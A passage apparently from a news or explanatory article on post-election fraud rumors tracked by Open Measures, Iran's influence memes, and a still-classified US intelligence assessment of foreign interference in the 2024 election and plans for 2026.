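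*After the Vote*, published on November 24 by Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful online content, reported that many accounts spread rumors of fraud around the election, including claims that power outages and faulty voting machines were part of a plot against Republican voters. The rumors came from accounts and communities that had spread similar stories about earlier elections. They declined quickly after Trump indicated that he was willing to accept the results, and they didn't lead to disruptive protests. Iran's campaign seems an unlikely source of rumors that Democrats had cheated, because its memes attacked Republicans, although Iran could also have wanted to inflame both sides.

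Official findings about Iran may take a long time to reach the public. The intelligence agencies finished their assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but it was still classified in September 2026, Matishak reported. According to people familiar with it, the agencies found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, but found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered. That finding doesn't measure how many minds the campaigns changed. For 2026, officials planned two more classified reports before the vote and no further public warnings. They also told Congress that AI tools had widened the range of groups running influence campaigns to include Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports.
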